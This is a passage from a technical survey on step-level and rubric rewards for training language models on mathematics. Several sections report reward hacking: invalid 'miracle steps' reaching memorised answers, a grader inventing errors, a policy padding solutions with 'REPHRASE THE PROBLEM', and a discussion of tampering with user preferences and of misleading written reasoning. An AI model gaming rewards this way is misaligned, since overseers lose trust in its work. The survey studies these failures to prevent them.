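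A reward model can be good at choosing solutions without being able to locate the errors in bad ones. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey, therefore recommends testing error detection separately. The best-known test is *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), which contains 3,400 solutions written by twelve models to problems ranging from grade-school to olympiad level. The grader must identify the earliest wrong step or report that there is none. A process reward model can do this by flagging the first step it scores below a threshold, such as 0.5.

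The score is

F1 = 2ab / (a + b),

where a is the accuracy on solutions with an error and b is the accuracy on solutions without one. A grader that never reports an error has b = 1 and a = 0, so it scores 0. One with a = 0.5 and b = 0.9 scores 0.64.

Annotators with doctoral-level expertise in mathematics supplied the labels, with reference solutions to help them. Zheng and colleagues kept a solution only if three annotators agreed, out of at most five. They discarded about 30% of the solutions, mostly because of disagreement, so the benchmark probably leaves out many of the solutions that are hardest to grade.

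In the original tests, process reward models trained on automatic labels did worse than both a model trained on PRM800K and general language models prompted to check each step. *Retrieval-Augmented Process Reward Model for Generalizable Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) lists average F1 scores of 49.3% for a prompted 32-billion-parameter general model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, and 45.5% for a 72-billion-parameter mathematics model from the same family.

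Step labels still matter in more recent comparisons. In *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (September 2026), Qwen2.5-Math-PRM, which had large-scale step supervision, scored best overall. The paper's own method beat it on the MATH portion, and a model trained on automatically guessed step labels scored very low.

### Writing a rubric for a problem

A grader can also work from a rubric, a list of criteria that each earn some credit. In *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025) used Gemini 2.5 Pro to write a ten-point rubric for each training problem. Their prompt requires criteria that a grader can observe, such as "correctly writes the distance formula", and forbids vague terms such as "rigor". The rubric must also be fair to every valid method. The prompt suggests 1 point for stating the goal and strategy,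 6 for deriving the necessary facts, and 3 for connecting them to the conclusion.

For the pens problem, the 6 points could go to using both the number of items and the total cost correctly, so the algebraic solution and the one based on the price difference could both earn full marks. *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection* (2025) takes a similar approach with more specific rubrics. Its prompt tells the grader to match the steps of an unexpected method to the criteria that play the same logical role. This works only if the grader understands the unexpected method.

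### Why several criteria help

A rubric with several criteria can separate answers that all fail a pass/fail check. *Rubric-Grounded Reinforcement Learning* (Bhattarai, Boureima and colleagues, 2026) sets the reward to the points earned divided by the points available. Suppose four failed attempts at the pens problem earn 1, 4, 7 and 7 points out of ten. GRPO would learn nothing from them with a pass/fail reward, but the rubric gives them advantages of −1.51, −0.30, +0.90 and +0.90. A rubric with M yes-or-no criteria can distinguish up to 2^M levels of quality.

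Using several criteria can also reduce noise. If the grader makes independent errors of similar size on each criterion, the noise variance in the total falls by a factor of W² / Σwⱼ², where wⱼ is the weight of criterion j and W is the sum of the weights. For weights of 1, 6 and 3, that factor is only 2.2, because one criterion has most of the weight. Errors are also often correlated, since misreading one line can affect the scores on several criteria.

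Bhattarai and colleagues tested the approach on about 100,000 questions drawn from scientific documents. A language model wrote 5 to 10 criteria for each question, and a smaller model graded the answers with access to the source passage, which the policy never saw. The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

| Test | Before training | After rubric training |
|---|---|---|
| New questions, rubric score | 26.1% | 71.7% |
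| GSM8K | 84.5% | 85.4% |
| MATH | 50.1% | 52.9% |
| GPQA Main | 25.2% | 33.9% |
| GPQA Diamond | 24.2% | 32.3% |

A version trained by imitation on answers from the same documents reached a rubric score of 41.8%. But a single model graded the answers in both training and testing, so some of the rubric gain may reflect that grader's preferences. The GPQA gains don't have this problem because those tests have answer keys. But the GPQA scores started at about the level of random guessing on four-option questions, so better answer formatting could explain part of the gains. The experiment was also run only once, with no pass/fail reward for comparison, so it doesn't show that having several criteria caused the improvement.

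### Right answers reached by invalid leaps

A model solving the pens problem might write 21 + 2n = 31, conclude that n = 5, and then give 3 as the answer. An outcome reward gives this full marks because 3 is correct. Mang and colleagues call such a jump a "miracle step", one of six kinds of faulty reasoning they found behind right answers. The others include checking a few cases and claiming a general rule, dividing by a quantity that might be zero, and making an error that happens not to affect the result.

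They suspect that models often remember the answer. When they made a model answer without any reasoning, the right answer was among its 64 most likely responses for 83% of the problems with miracle steps, compared with 63% of the problems with other faulty reasoning. This fits the explanation but doesn't prove it, since some answers may be easier to guess.

To grade solutions during training, they trained a 4-billion-parameter model to predict the rubric scores that Gemini would give. Its F1 score for detecting solutions with right answers but faulty reasoning was 0.69, compared with 0.38 for an existing process reward model and 0.55 for a general model of similar size that was given a list of the six error types. Even so, 17.6% of the solutions that received a perfect 10 had faulty reasoning.

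Mang and colleagues then trained two copies of another 4-billion-parameter model with the same settings, one on final answers and one on rubric scores. They counted a problem from the AIME 2024 competition as solved if at least one of 1,024 attempts had both a right answer and sound reasoning. The model trained on final answers solved 26.7% of the problems, and the one trained on rubric scores solved 62.6%. Across four benchmarks, miracle steps fell from 175 to 50. Harmless errors rose from 67 to 118, perhaps because the solutions became longer and more detailed.

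Gemini wrote the rubrics, supplied the training scores and judged the final results, so a bias in its grading could have inflated the gain. Human checks reduce that concern, because they found good agreement with Gemini's verdicts and no preference for the rubric-trained model. It is unclear how much of the gain came from the rubrics and how much from Gemini's skill as a grader, because there was no comparison in which Gemini graded without rubrics.

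### Tying criteria to steps

Mang and colleagues' reward is one number for the whole solution. Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning*, first published in May, assign credit to individual steps as follows:

1. The policy writes its solution in numbered steps.
2. A language model checks each criterion and records which step it concerns.
3. Criteria for standard reasoning share 0.8 points, and those for optional extras, such as checking the answer another way, share 1 point. Criteria for known errors share a penalty of 1 point.
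4. The training program adds up the points for each step. It then subtracts the group's average for that step number and divides by the standard deviation.
5. It adds the result to the ordinary GRPO advantage from the outcome reward.

Take a group of Solutions A, B and C to the pens problem, where B slips in the last line and C swaps the prices in the second. Suppose each of the four lines can earn 0.2 points for standard reasoning, while the swap and the slip each cost 0.5. C's third line follows correctly from its second, so it earns credit too. The advantages come out as follows:

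| Solution | Line 1 | Line 2 | Line 3 | Line 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +1.41 | +2.12 | +1.41 | +2.43 |
| B | −0.71 | 0 | −0.71 | −2.07 |
| C | −0.71 | −2.12 | −0.71 | −0.37 |

The two mistakes get by far the largest penalties. B's price equation avoids a penalty because C got the same line wrong. But B's other two correct lines still get negative advantages because the outcome part applies to the whole solution. If every attempt fails, the outcome part is zero, but the rubric can still reward the better steps.

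Comparing steps by their position in the solution works best when all the solutions follow a similar plan. The second step of a solution without algebra may have a different purpose from the second step of an algebraic one, so the difference between their scores may be weak evidence of which step is better.

Xie and colleagues trained two sizes of Qwen3, with its extended thinking mode switched off. The table gives average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks.

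| Training | 8 billion parameters | 32 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.4% | 54.6% |
| GRPO, outcome reward | 58.5% | 61.7% |
| DAPO, outcome reward | 67.3% | 72.3% |
| Rubric score for the whole solution | 69.0% | 73.1% |
| Rubric scores for steps | 72.5% | 75.8% |

DAPO, a refined version of GRPO, is the fairest outcome-reward baseline because the step-level method uses its settings. Step-level rubrics beat DAPO by 5.3 points on the smaller model and 3.5 on the larger one.

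Where the feedback is given seems to matter more than which type of criterion is used. Step-level scoring with only one of the three types still beat whole-solution scoring by 2.9 to 4.3 points on the 8-billion-parameter model. Without the normalisation across solutions, accuracy fell to 56.8%, and the model ended up writing each solution as a single step.

Xie and colleagues also report better reasoning on the AIME 2025 competition. The smaller model gave a right answer with no wrong steps in 14 of 30 solutions, compared with 10 of 29 with whole-solution rubrics. That difference is too small to be reliable on its own. In a sample of 960 solutions, the share stuck in repeated self-correction fell from 48.1% to 26.5%.

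### Graded scores for proofs

An outcome reward doesn't work for most proofs, because the problem already states the conclusion. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) score the whole proof instead. A complete and rigorous proof earns 1, a generally sound one with minor errors or omissions earns 0.5, and one with a fatal flaw earns 0. The same rubric applies to every problem, and the grader doesn't need a reference solution.

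Shao and colleagues trained the grader on proofs that mathematical experts had scored. Its reward was 1 − |s′ − s|, where s was the expert's score and s′ was the grader's. But a grader could earn full reward by guessing the right score while reporting errors that didn't exist. They therefore trained a second model, the meta-verifier, to judge whether the reported errors were real and justified the score, and multiplied the grader's reward by the meta-verifier's rating. The average rating rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the grader's scores remained as accurate as before.

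The model that writes proofs also has to assess its own work. Its reward is

R = 0.76 · (proof score) + 0.24 · (quality of the self-assessment),

provided that it follows the required format. A fatally flawed proof earns up to 0.24 if the model admits the flaw and nothing if it calls the proof perfect. A correct proof with an accurate self-assessment earns 1.

As the proofs improved, their errors became harder for people to find. The researchers had the grader analyse each proof many times and used the meta-verifier to check the errors it reported. Each proof's label was the lowest score supported by enough confirmed analyses, or 1 if no analysis found a real error. The researchers sent unclear cases to experts or discarded them. In the last two rounds of training, this process completely replaced human labelling.

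The final model solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition, where the best human score was 90. Experts checked these proofs. The results required a large search, which began with 64 proofs per problem and 64 analyses of each proof.

Shao and colleagues did not train the same model with a different reward, so these results don't show how much the graded scores contributed. They compared the model with GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 91 easier problems, and it did better in every category, but its own grader did the marking.

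More recent graders use a similar design. *AdvancedMathBench* (July 2026) trains a grader with rewards from a meta-verifier and accepts a proof only if eight separate checks all approve it. This method reached an F1 of 82.1%, substantially above GPT-5.5 at its highest reasoning setting. Requiring all eight approvals catches more errors but also rejects more correct proofs. If each check independently approves a correct proof 95% of the time, all eight will approve it only 66% of the time.

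### How much writing remains

Language models now do most of the writing that a new problem requires.

| Method | Needed for each training problem | Needed once |
|---|---|---|
| Lightman and colleagues | About 67 human step labels | Labelling instructions |
| Mang and colleagues | A model-written rubric and a reference answer | Prompts and a trained grader |
| Xie and colleagues | A model-written rubric based on right and wrong solutions, and a reference answer | Prompts and point budgets |
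| Bhattarai and colleagues | 5 to 10 model-written criteria and a source passage | Prompts |
| Shao and colleagues | No rubric or reference answer | One rubric, expert scores and a trained grader |

A reward model trained on the human labels in PRM800K can score new problems without more labels, but it may score them poorly if they differ too much from the problems it was trained on.

Problem-specific rubrics take few model calls to write, but they depend on a model that can solve the problem. Mang and colleagues needed one Gemini call per problem, and estimate that having Gemini score every step directly would have taken about 200. But they dropped about a tenth of their problems because Gemini's answer disagreed with the reference answer. Those problems were probably among the hardest, where partial credit would be most useful.

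Grading the attempts still takes a lot of computation even when the rubric is easy to produce. Bhattarai and colleagues sampled 32 answers to each of 64 questions per update, so each update required 2,048 calls to the grader.

### The safety argument

Some researchers favour step feedback for safety as well as accuracy. Lightman and colleagues, citing Stuhlmüller and Byun's essay *Supervise process, not outcomes* (2022), argue that step feedback directly rewards reasoning that people endorse. An outcome reward relies on good results as a stand-in for good behaviour, and a model may find ways to get those results without behaving well. Step feedback should also make the reasoning easier for people to follow.

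Uesato and colleagues also argue that rating each step can remove an incentive for tampering, which means interfering with the source of the reward. An assistant rewarded for a user's total satisfaction over many conversations could raise that total by gradually making the user's preferences easier to satisfy. If people instead rate each action when it happens, a later change in the user's preferences doesn't increase the reward for the action that caused it. This protection requires the training algorithm to credit each action only with its own rating. The step-reward version of GRPO also credits an action with later ratings, which restores the incentive.

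Safer training methods often reduce performance, which discourages developers from using them. Lightman and colleagues found that grading steps improved performance, as their step-trained reward model was better at choosing right answers than one trained on final answers. But mathematics is an unusually favourable case because a wrong step usually leads to a wrong answer, so feedback on steps and feedback on outcomes mostly agree. In other tasks, a bad step such as manipulating a user can improve the measured outcome.

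Step feedback also requires people to understand the steps. Uesato and colleagues give the example of computer chip design, where power use and area are easy to measure but judging each design decision takes detailed expertise. They also caution that a model's written reasoning may not match the computation that produces its answer. A common reply to the safety argument for step feedback is that grading the reasoning may teach a model to write steps that look good to the grader but reveal less about how it reached its answer.

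## Measuring whether each step makes progress

A training program can score a step by having a model finish the solution from that point several times and counting how often the final answer is right. Each sampled completion is called a rollout. The method needs problems with known answers, but the program doesn't have to read the step, and it needs no list of expected equations, human labels or rubrics.

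### Scoring steps with rollouts

This example returns to Solution B to the pens problem, with the question restated at the start. The program stops after each line and samples eight completions. The counts below are invented, and the last column uses the true chances of success assumed earlier.

| Solution so far ends with | Right answers out of 8 | Score | Measured change | True change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
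| The question alone | 4 | 0.500 | | |
| Restatement | 3 | 0.375 | −0.125 | 0 |
| p + n = 7 | 5 | 0.625 | +0.250 | +0.10 |
| 3p + 5n = 27 | 6 | 0.750 | +0.125 | +0.20 |
| 21 + 2n = 27 | 7 | 0.875 | +0.125 | +0.10 |
| n = 6 | 0 | 0 | −0.875 | −0.90 |

The error in the last line stands out, but the smaller changes are unreliable. The harmless restatement seems to hurt progress, and p + n = 7 gets twice as much credit as the price equation when it should get half as much.

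If the true chance of success is q, a score from K completions has a standard error of √(q(1 − q)/K). For q = 0.5 and K = 8, that is 0.18. A step's measured change is the difference between two such scores, so its standard error is about 0.25, which is larger than any of the real improvements in the table. The step p + n = 7 raises the chance of success from 0.5 to 0.6, yet its measured change would be negative about a quarter of the time. Reducing that standard error to 0.05 would take about 200 completions at each point.

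*Skip-Connected Rollouts for Mid-Trajectory Rewards in GRPO* (2026) raises the same objection. With too few samples, many steps get credit with the wrong sign, and GRPO's single reward for the whole solution is less precise but safer. The errors are largest early in a solution, while near the end the rollout scores approach the outcome reward.

Scoring this one short attempt takes 40 completions, since the last line already contains an answer and needs none. For a solution of L tokens with T steps, generating K completions per step takes roughly KLT/2 tokens in total. With eight completions per step, a 23,000-token chain cut into 100 steps would need about 9 million tokens. *InT* (2026) calls this kind of branching "prohibitively expensive" for reasoning traces.

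### Math-Shepherd

One way to limit computation is to collect rollout scores once and train a process reward model to predict them. This approach goes back to *Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023), which defines the quality of a step as its potential to lead to the right answer. The researchers sampled about 440,000 solutions to GSM8K and MATH problems and had a 7-billion-parameter model complete each one eight times from every step. A step's "soft" label is the share of its completions that reach the right answer, and its "hard" label is 1 if any do and 0 otherwise. The researchers trained on hard labels, which fit standard language-model training, and found that soft labels produced similar results.

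They then used the reward model in PPO, with a reward at the end of each step. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

| Model and test | Before reinforcement learning | With an outcome reward model | With Math-Shepherd |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B, GSM8K | 66.6 | 70.8 | 73.2 |
| LLaMA2-7B, MATH | 19.2 | 20.8 | 21.6 |
| Mistral-7B, GSM8K | 77.9 | 81.8 | 84.1 |
| Mistral-7B, MATH | 28.6 | 31.3 | 33.0 |

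Step rewards added between 0.8 and 2.4 percentage points compared with a trained model that predicts whether a solution is correct. This doesn't show that step rewards beat a program that checks the answer.

To test the labels, the researchers graded 160 GSM8K steps by hand. With a 70-billion-parameter model and four completions per step, 86% of the hard labels were right. More completions made the labels worse, because a step is labeled correct if any completion succeeds. If a fraction q of completions succeed, a step gets a positive label with probability 1 − (1 − q)ᴺ, where N is the number of completions. A wrong step from which the model recovers 10% of the time is therefore labeled correct 34% of the time with four completions, 57% with eight and 99.9% with 64.

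The reward model also became less useful as the policy improved. Before reinforcement learning, it chose correct MATH solutions from 256 candidates more often than a majority vote did (37.3% against 35.1%). Afterwards, the majority vote did better (42.3% against 41.1%). Wang, Li and colleagues suggest that the original reward model was no longer good enough to judge the stronger policy.

### Recoverable errors

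Alibaba's Qwen team tried rollout labels on a larger scale and found that they were poor at locating mistakes. For *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025), the team trained 7-billion-parameter reward models on labels from different sources and tested the models on ProcessBench, where the task is to find the first wrong step. The table shows F1 scores in per cent.

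| Source of labels | Training samples | Grade-school problems | OlympiadBench | Average of four sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd's rollouts | 440,000 | 62.5 | 13.7 | 28.9 |
| Qwen's rollouts | 860,000 | 74.0 | 19.4 | 40.1 |
| Language-model judge | The same 860,000 | 60.9 | 39.4 | 46.5 |
| Humans (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 68.2 | 50.7 | 56.5 |

Rollouts gave the best labels for grade-school problems but did badly on olympiad problems. There, the model trained on Qwen's rollouts found the first error in only 12.7% of flawed solutions and accepted only 41.3% of sound ones.

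Zhang and colleagues explain that a rollout measures whether the completing model can still succeed, not whether the step is correct. Suppose a solution to the pens problem contains the swapped equation 5p + 3n = 27, and two of eight completions correct the swap. The equation then gets the hard label "correct". Its soft label is 0.25, but a correct step in a harder problem could get the same score. On a very hard problem, all eight completions may fail after a correct step, and the step then gets the hard label "wrong".

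Raising the threshold for a positive label above one success in eight made the reward models worse. A stricter rule catches more recoverable errors, but it also rejects correct steps that are hard to continue from.

The clearest test uses solutions that reach the right answer despite a wrong step, because they show that the error was recoverable. On such solutions, a Qwen model identified the wrong step 3.8% of the time when trained on Math-Shepherd's labels and 38.2% of the time when trained on PRM800K.

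To fix this, the team kept a solution only if the rollouts and a language-model judge agreed on where the error was. This left about 40% of the data, and training on it worked about as well as training on all of the judge's labels. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on a larger filtered set reached an average F1 of 73.5%.

However, the ranking of the label sources reversed when the reward models chose the best of eight complete solutions. Average accuracy was 65.9% with rollout labels, 65.3% with the judge's labels and 64.9% with human labels, all below the 66.2% from a majority vote. How much the mislabelled steps matter therefore depends on whether anyone will rely on the reasoning. If the aim is only to train a model to reach right answers, an error that the model nearly always corrects does little harm, and its chance of recovering from the error is useful information.

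### Why the reward should be the change in success rate

A reward equal to the success rate would favour padding. In the pens problem, it would give 0.80 to a restatement placed after the price equation but only 0.60 to p + n = 7. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* proves that the change in success rate is a valid step reward under any policy, and that rewarding the success rate itself can lead to the wrong policy.

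Setlur and colleagues show the same problem in beam search, which extends several partial solutions at once and keeps only the highest-scoring ones. In their example, one step lowers the chance of success by 0.05 from a promising position, and another raises it by 0.20 from a weaker one. Ranking by success rate keeps the first step and drops the second, even though only the second made progress.

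They also saw this in training when they rewarded a policy partly for how often a strong model could finish its partial solutions. The policy learned to begin every solution with "REPHRASE THE PROBLEM", and it usually failed to solve the question. Only one of the four examples they print has the right answer. A strong model can solve most problems from the question alone, so restating the question earned a high reward at no risk.

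Subtracting the previous success rate would make no difference if training compared every possible next step, because the same amount would be subtracted from each. But training samples only a few steps, and the updates are noisier without the subtraction. Setlur and colleagues say that policies rewarded for the change in success rate behave better because of this lower noise.

### Process advantage verifiers

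Setlur and colleagues propose a method that uses two models. The policy π writes the solutions, and a separate prover μ completes them from intermediate points to measure progress. The prover's advantage, A^μ(s, a), is the change in the prover's success rate when step a extends the partial solution s. A "process advantage verifier" is a model trained to predict this change, so that training doesn't need new rollouts for every attempt.

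In the policy-gradient update, each step is multiplied by an effective reward,

Q^π(s, a) + α A^μ(s, a),

where Q^π is the policy's own chance of a right answer after the step, and α sets the weight of the prover's advantage. A step that helps the prover can therefore get positive credit even in an attempt that fails.

Each step receives only its own A^μ, the change it makes in the prover's success rate. If it also received the changes from later steps, the intermediate success rates would cancel, as in potential-based shaping. But rewarding only the immediate change would train the policy to take steps that help the prover, even when they don't help the policy itself. The reward therefore also includes Q^π, which depends on the policy's own results.

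#### Why the policy's own advantages add nothing

Suppose the policy is also the prover, so that μ = π. Since A^π = Q^π − V^π, the effective reward becomes

Q^π + α(Q^π − V^π) = (1 + α)Q^π − αV^π.

V^π(s) is the same for every step the policy might take from s, so subtracting it leaves the average update unchanged. The result is the ordinary outcome update multiplied by 1 + α, which has the same effect as a higher learning rate.

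#### Provers that are too strong or too weak

A prover that never succeeds has a success rate of 0 before and after every step, so all its advantages are 0. One that always succeeds has the same problem, with a success rate of 1 throughout.

A simple way to build a stronger prover is to give the policy K attempts from each point and count a success if any attempt is right. If one attempt succeeds with probability Q, all K fail with probability (1 − Q)ᴷ. The prover's success rate is therefore

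Q^μ = 1 − (1 − Q)ᴷ.

If a step changes the policy's chance of success from V to Q, the prover's advantage is

A^μ = [1 − (1 − Q)ᴷ] − [1 − (1 − V)ᴷ] = (1 − V)ᴷ − (1 − Q)ᴷ.

As K grows, both terms shrink towards 0 as long as V and Q are above 0. A very strong prover therefore gives almost no credit or blame to any step that leaves some chance of success. It can still detect a step that makes success impossible, because Q = 0 gives an advantage close to −1.

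When the chances are much smaller than 1/K, the formula is approximately K(Q − V), so the prover makes the difference about K times larger. The table compares the price equation in the pens problem with a useful step on a much harder problem.

| Attempts per point, K | Pens problem, 0.60 to 0.80 | Hard problem, 0.02 to 0.10 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (the policy itself) | 0.20 | 0.08 |
| 4 | 0.02 | 0.27 |
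| 32 | 0.00 | 0.49 |
| 256 | 0.00 | 0.01 |

Extra attempts help on the hard problem up to a point, but on the pens problem they quickly remove the signal. The best number of attempts depends on how often the policy already succeeds.

#### How a weaker prover can help

If a policy nearly always succeeds, a weaker prover may be better at distinguishing its good steps from its bad ones. Suppose a strong policy solves a problem 98% of the time after a clear step and 97% of the time after a confusing one, while a weaker prover succeeds 70% and 30% of the time from the same two points. The prover's 40-point gap shows which step was better much more clearly than the policy's 1-point gap.

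The steps that help the prover also have to be reasonably similar to the ones that help the policy. A prover that can solve the pens problem only by trying one notebook, then two, then three might do worse after a line of algebra, even if algebra is the policy's best method.

Setlur and colleagues express these two requirements in a theorem. For small updates, the policy's improvement is at least proportional to

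Var(A^μ) + E[A^μ · A^π],

where the variance and average are over the steps the policy might take. The variance is large when the prover distinguishes between steps. The other term is positive when the prover and policy tend to prefer the same steps, and negative when they disagree. Nothing in the formula requires the prover to be the better solver. The theorem does assume exact advantages, which real verifiers can only approximate.

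### Results with process advantage verifiers

Setlur and colleagues trained Gemma models with 2 billion and 9 billion parameters on MATH, limiting solutions to 512 tokens. Training with process advantage verifiers raised accuracy by 11 percentage points for the smaller model and 15 for the larger. Both scored more than 7 points higher than the same models trained with an outcome reward model. They reached the outcome-trained models' accuracy in about a sixth as many training iterations.

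The smaller model was the best prover for both policies. The policies became better solvers than their provers within a few updates but kept benefiting from the rewards. In beam search, a 27-billion-parameter policy also did better with a 9-billion-parameter prover than with itself as the prover. With the smallest policy, a prover that had four attempts per point worked better than one with two or 32.

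The policies also found a wider range of solutions. With up to 128 attempts per problem, the smaller model solved over 7 percentage points more problems than its outcome-trained version. With 64 or more attempts, the outcome-trained version did worse than it had before reinforcement learning, perhaps because its attempts had become too similar.

The sixfold saving doesn't include the computation needed to build the verifiers. Each training set had more than 300,000 partial solutions with about 20 completions per partial solution, or roughly 6 million completions. As with Math-Shepherd, the baseline was a trained outcome model, so the size of the gain over direct answer checking is unclear.

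Finding a suitable prover can also be difficult. *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (2025) points out that progress rewards are zero if the prover never succeeds. It tested two provers that gave nonzero advantages about 50% and 60% of the time, but neither was well matched to the policy, which the paper suggests is why they didn't help.

### VinePPO

*VinePPO* (Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2024) replaces PPO's value model with estimates from the policy's own rollouts, and it improves on standard training. At each step, the policy writes nine completions, and the share that reach the right answer becomes the estimated value. The method uses these completions only to estimate values, not to train the policy directly.

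This is consistent with the result that the policy's own advantages add nothing to the average update. VinePPO is designed to produce the same average update as outcome training, but with less error in the credit for each step.

PPO's value model was often inaccurate. Kazemnejad and colleagues ran 256 completions from each step to get accurate reference values. The value model was within 0.05 of the reference at most 65% of the time, compared with 70–90% for VinePPO. When used to pick the best of five possible next steps, it did little better than chance for most of training. It also became less accurate later in a solution, where the text was less like its training data, while VinePPO's rollout estimates became more accurate.

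The experiments used a 1.1-billion-parameter and a 7-billion-parameter model on GSM8K and MATH. VinePPO beat PPO and GRPO on both datasets. Its updates took up to five times as long as PPO's with the smaller model and twice as long with the larger, but it needed far fewer of them. It reached PPO's best accuracy in a third of the time with the smaller model and two-thirds with the larger. Accuracy rose as the number of completions increased from one to three to nine.

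*Segmental Advantage Estimation* (2026) provides further evidence that accurate credit matters. It calculates a reference advantage for a stretch of text using 32 rollouts at each end. Training methods whose estimates were closer to this reference also produced better models.

Setlur and colleagues argue that a separate prover should give larger gains than VinePPO's approach. They base this on their theorem and a small synthetic task, but they did not compare the two methods directly on mathematics problems.

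Zhang notes that VinePPO restarts from a partial solution by feeding the text back into the model, which may not exactly reproduce the model's internal state when it first wrote that text. Strictly speaking, the estimated values apply only to the restarted version.

### Longer reasoning chains

Most of the steps that Kazemnejad and colleagues measured had almost no effect on the chance of success, so much of the computation in step-by-step rollouts goes to steps that deserve little credit or blame. Later methods save computation by measuring progress at fewer points in the chain.

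Guo, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Segment Policy Optimization*, divide solutions into segments instead of individual steps. For short solutions, a new segment begins after every five tokens to which the policy had given a low probability, since the reasoning is more likely to change direction there. (*Credit Assignment with Resets in Language Model Reasoning* (2026) has the model mark where each thought begins and ends as it writes, so the program doesn't have to work out the boundaries afterwards.)

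On GSM8K, a 1.1-billion-parameter model scored 56.7% with this method and 45.7% with GRPO. Rollouts explain only part of the difference, because the method also restricts training to the low-probability tokens. Adding that restriction to GRPO raised its score to 53.6%.

For longer solutions, Guo and colleagues arrange the rollouts in a tree. The policy writes six openings, continues each in six ways, and then completes each continuation in six ways, for 216 full solutions. A branch's value is the average result of the solutions that grow from it, and its advantage is its value minus the average value of its siblings. The policy can also train on every branch, so the rollouts aren't discarded.

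They tested this on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small reasoning model, with training limits of 2,000 and then 4,000 tokens. The table shows accuracy on 500 MATH problems.

| Token limit in testing | Before training | GRPO | Tree of rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 56.6% | 62.0% | 73.6% |
| 4,000 | 74.0% | 75.2% | 82.8% |
| 32,000 | 83.8% | 84.0% | 84.8% |

The advantage nearly disappears when the token limit is high enough for the model to finish. The model seems to have learned from better credit to reach answers in fewer tokens, with little effect on which problems it could solve. The two methods also tied on AIME 2024 at the highest limit.

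The most recent test uses stronger models and cuts each solution only once. In *Double-Rollout Reinforcement Learning with Sampling-based Reward Estimation* (Qian, Mosallanezhad and colleagues, 2026), a team at NVIDIA kept the first 90% of each reasoning chain, sampled eight endings, and replaced the original outcome reward with their average result. Because each ending is about a tenth of the original length, sampling eight roughly doubles the computation needed for sampling. The team thinks VinePPO and Segment Policy Optimization require too much computation for modern reasoning chains.

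The idea came from a check on how often a right answer depended on luck. When the models had solved a hard problem with an unusually short chain, new endings generated from the first 90% of that chain were right only about 74% of the time. Many wrong answers also followed reasoning that could lead to the right one. If an attempt with a wrong answer earns a positive advantage, the training program replaces its ending with a successful one generated from the same reasoning, so that the model doesn't learn the wrong answer.

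The table gives accuracy in per cent for two models with 30 billion parameters. The column for larger groups shows GRPO with 128 attempts per problem instead of 16.

| Model and test | Before training | GRPO | GRPO, larger groups | Double rollout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-3-Nano, AIME 2026 | 89.6 | 91.5 | 91.9 | 95.4 |
| Qwen3, AIME 2026 | 87.1 | 89.0 | 87.5 | 90.0 |
| Nemotron-3-Nano, LiveCodeBench v6 | 67.6 | 70.9 | 70.6 | 70.7 |
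| Qwen3, LiveCodeBench v6 | 66.3 | 70.8 | 74.1 | 72.1 |

The gains in mathematics are encouraging but small in absolute terms, since 3.9 points on AIME is about one problem. The method was not the best for either model on the LiveCodeBench v6 programming problems, though it led on the previous version of that test. Qian and colleagues also chose each method's best checkpoint using the same tests they report, which probably makes all the trained scores somewhat too high.

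Accuracy depended heavily on where the chain was cut. Cutting Nemotron's chains at 50%, 75% or 90% gave accuracies between 93.8% and 95.4% on AIME 2026. Cutting at 99% lowered accuracy to 90.6%, because the remaining text often already contained the answer. Cutting within the first quarter made the model worse than it was before training, because the score then mostly measured how hard the problem was. The method gives every token of an attempt the same advantage, so it can correct for a lucky or unlucky ending but can't identify which earlier steps helped.

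## Step rewards without step labels or rollouts

Some methods produce step rewards without human step labels or rollouts. They start from final answers, which many datasets include, and get step scores from the model's own probabilities or from a reward model trained on whole solutions.

### Rising confidence in the right answer

A step that brings a solution closer to the answer should make the model more confident of that answer. A training program can measure this without sampling any completions. It cuts the reasoning at some point, appends the reference answer, and reads off the probability that the model gives to it. *GeneralThinker* (2026) does this once per solution. *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* does it after every step, in a method named SWAP. The confidence after step k is

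ℓₖ = (1/|a\*|) · log p(a\* | x, s₁, …, sₖ),

where x is the question, a\* is the reference answer and |a\*| is its length in tokens. A step earns credit only if it raises ℓ above its previous best:

Δₖ = max(0, ℓₖ − the highest earlier ℓ).

SWAP also penalizes solutions longer than the median length of the correct solutions in the group. A solution that is 50% too long loses 0.5 in total, and more of the loss falls on steps with smaller gains over the previous step. The table shows such a solution to the pens problem, with invented probabilities. The model starts with a probability of 0.20 for the answer 3.

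| Step | Probability of "3" | Credit | Length penalty | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p + n = 7 | 0.25 | 0.22 | −0.08 | 0.15 |
| 3p + 5n = 27 | 0.40 | 0.47 | −0.06 | 0.41 |
| "Perhaps n = 4." | 0.20 | 0 | −0.19 | −0.19 |
| "No, that would cost 29." | 0.40 | 0 | −0.05 | −0.05 |
| 21 + 2n = 27 | 0.60 | 0.41 | −0.06 | 0.34 |
| n = 3 | 0.95 | 0.46 | −0.06 | 0.40 |

The wrong guess halves the probability, and rejecting it only restores the earlier level. If the program rewarded every rise, the rejection would earn 0.69, and a model could earn that repeatedly by making and withdrawing bad guesses. Comparing each new probability with the previous best prevents this.

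SWAP adds these step rewards to the ordinary GRPO advantage with a weight of 0.3. The table shows averages over six benchmarks for the first two models and five for the third.

| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Tokens before | Tokens after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 42.3% | 46.5% | 9,988 | 4,367 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 57.8% | 59.5% | 11,733 | 5,872 |
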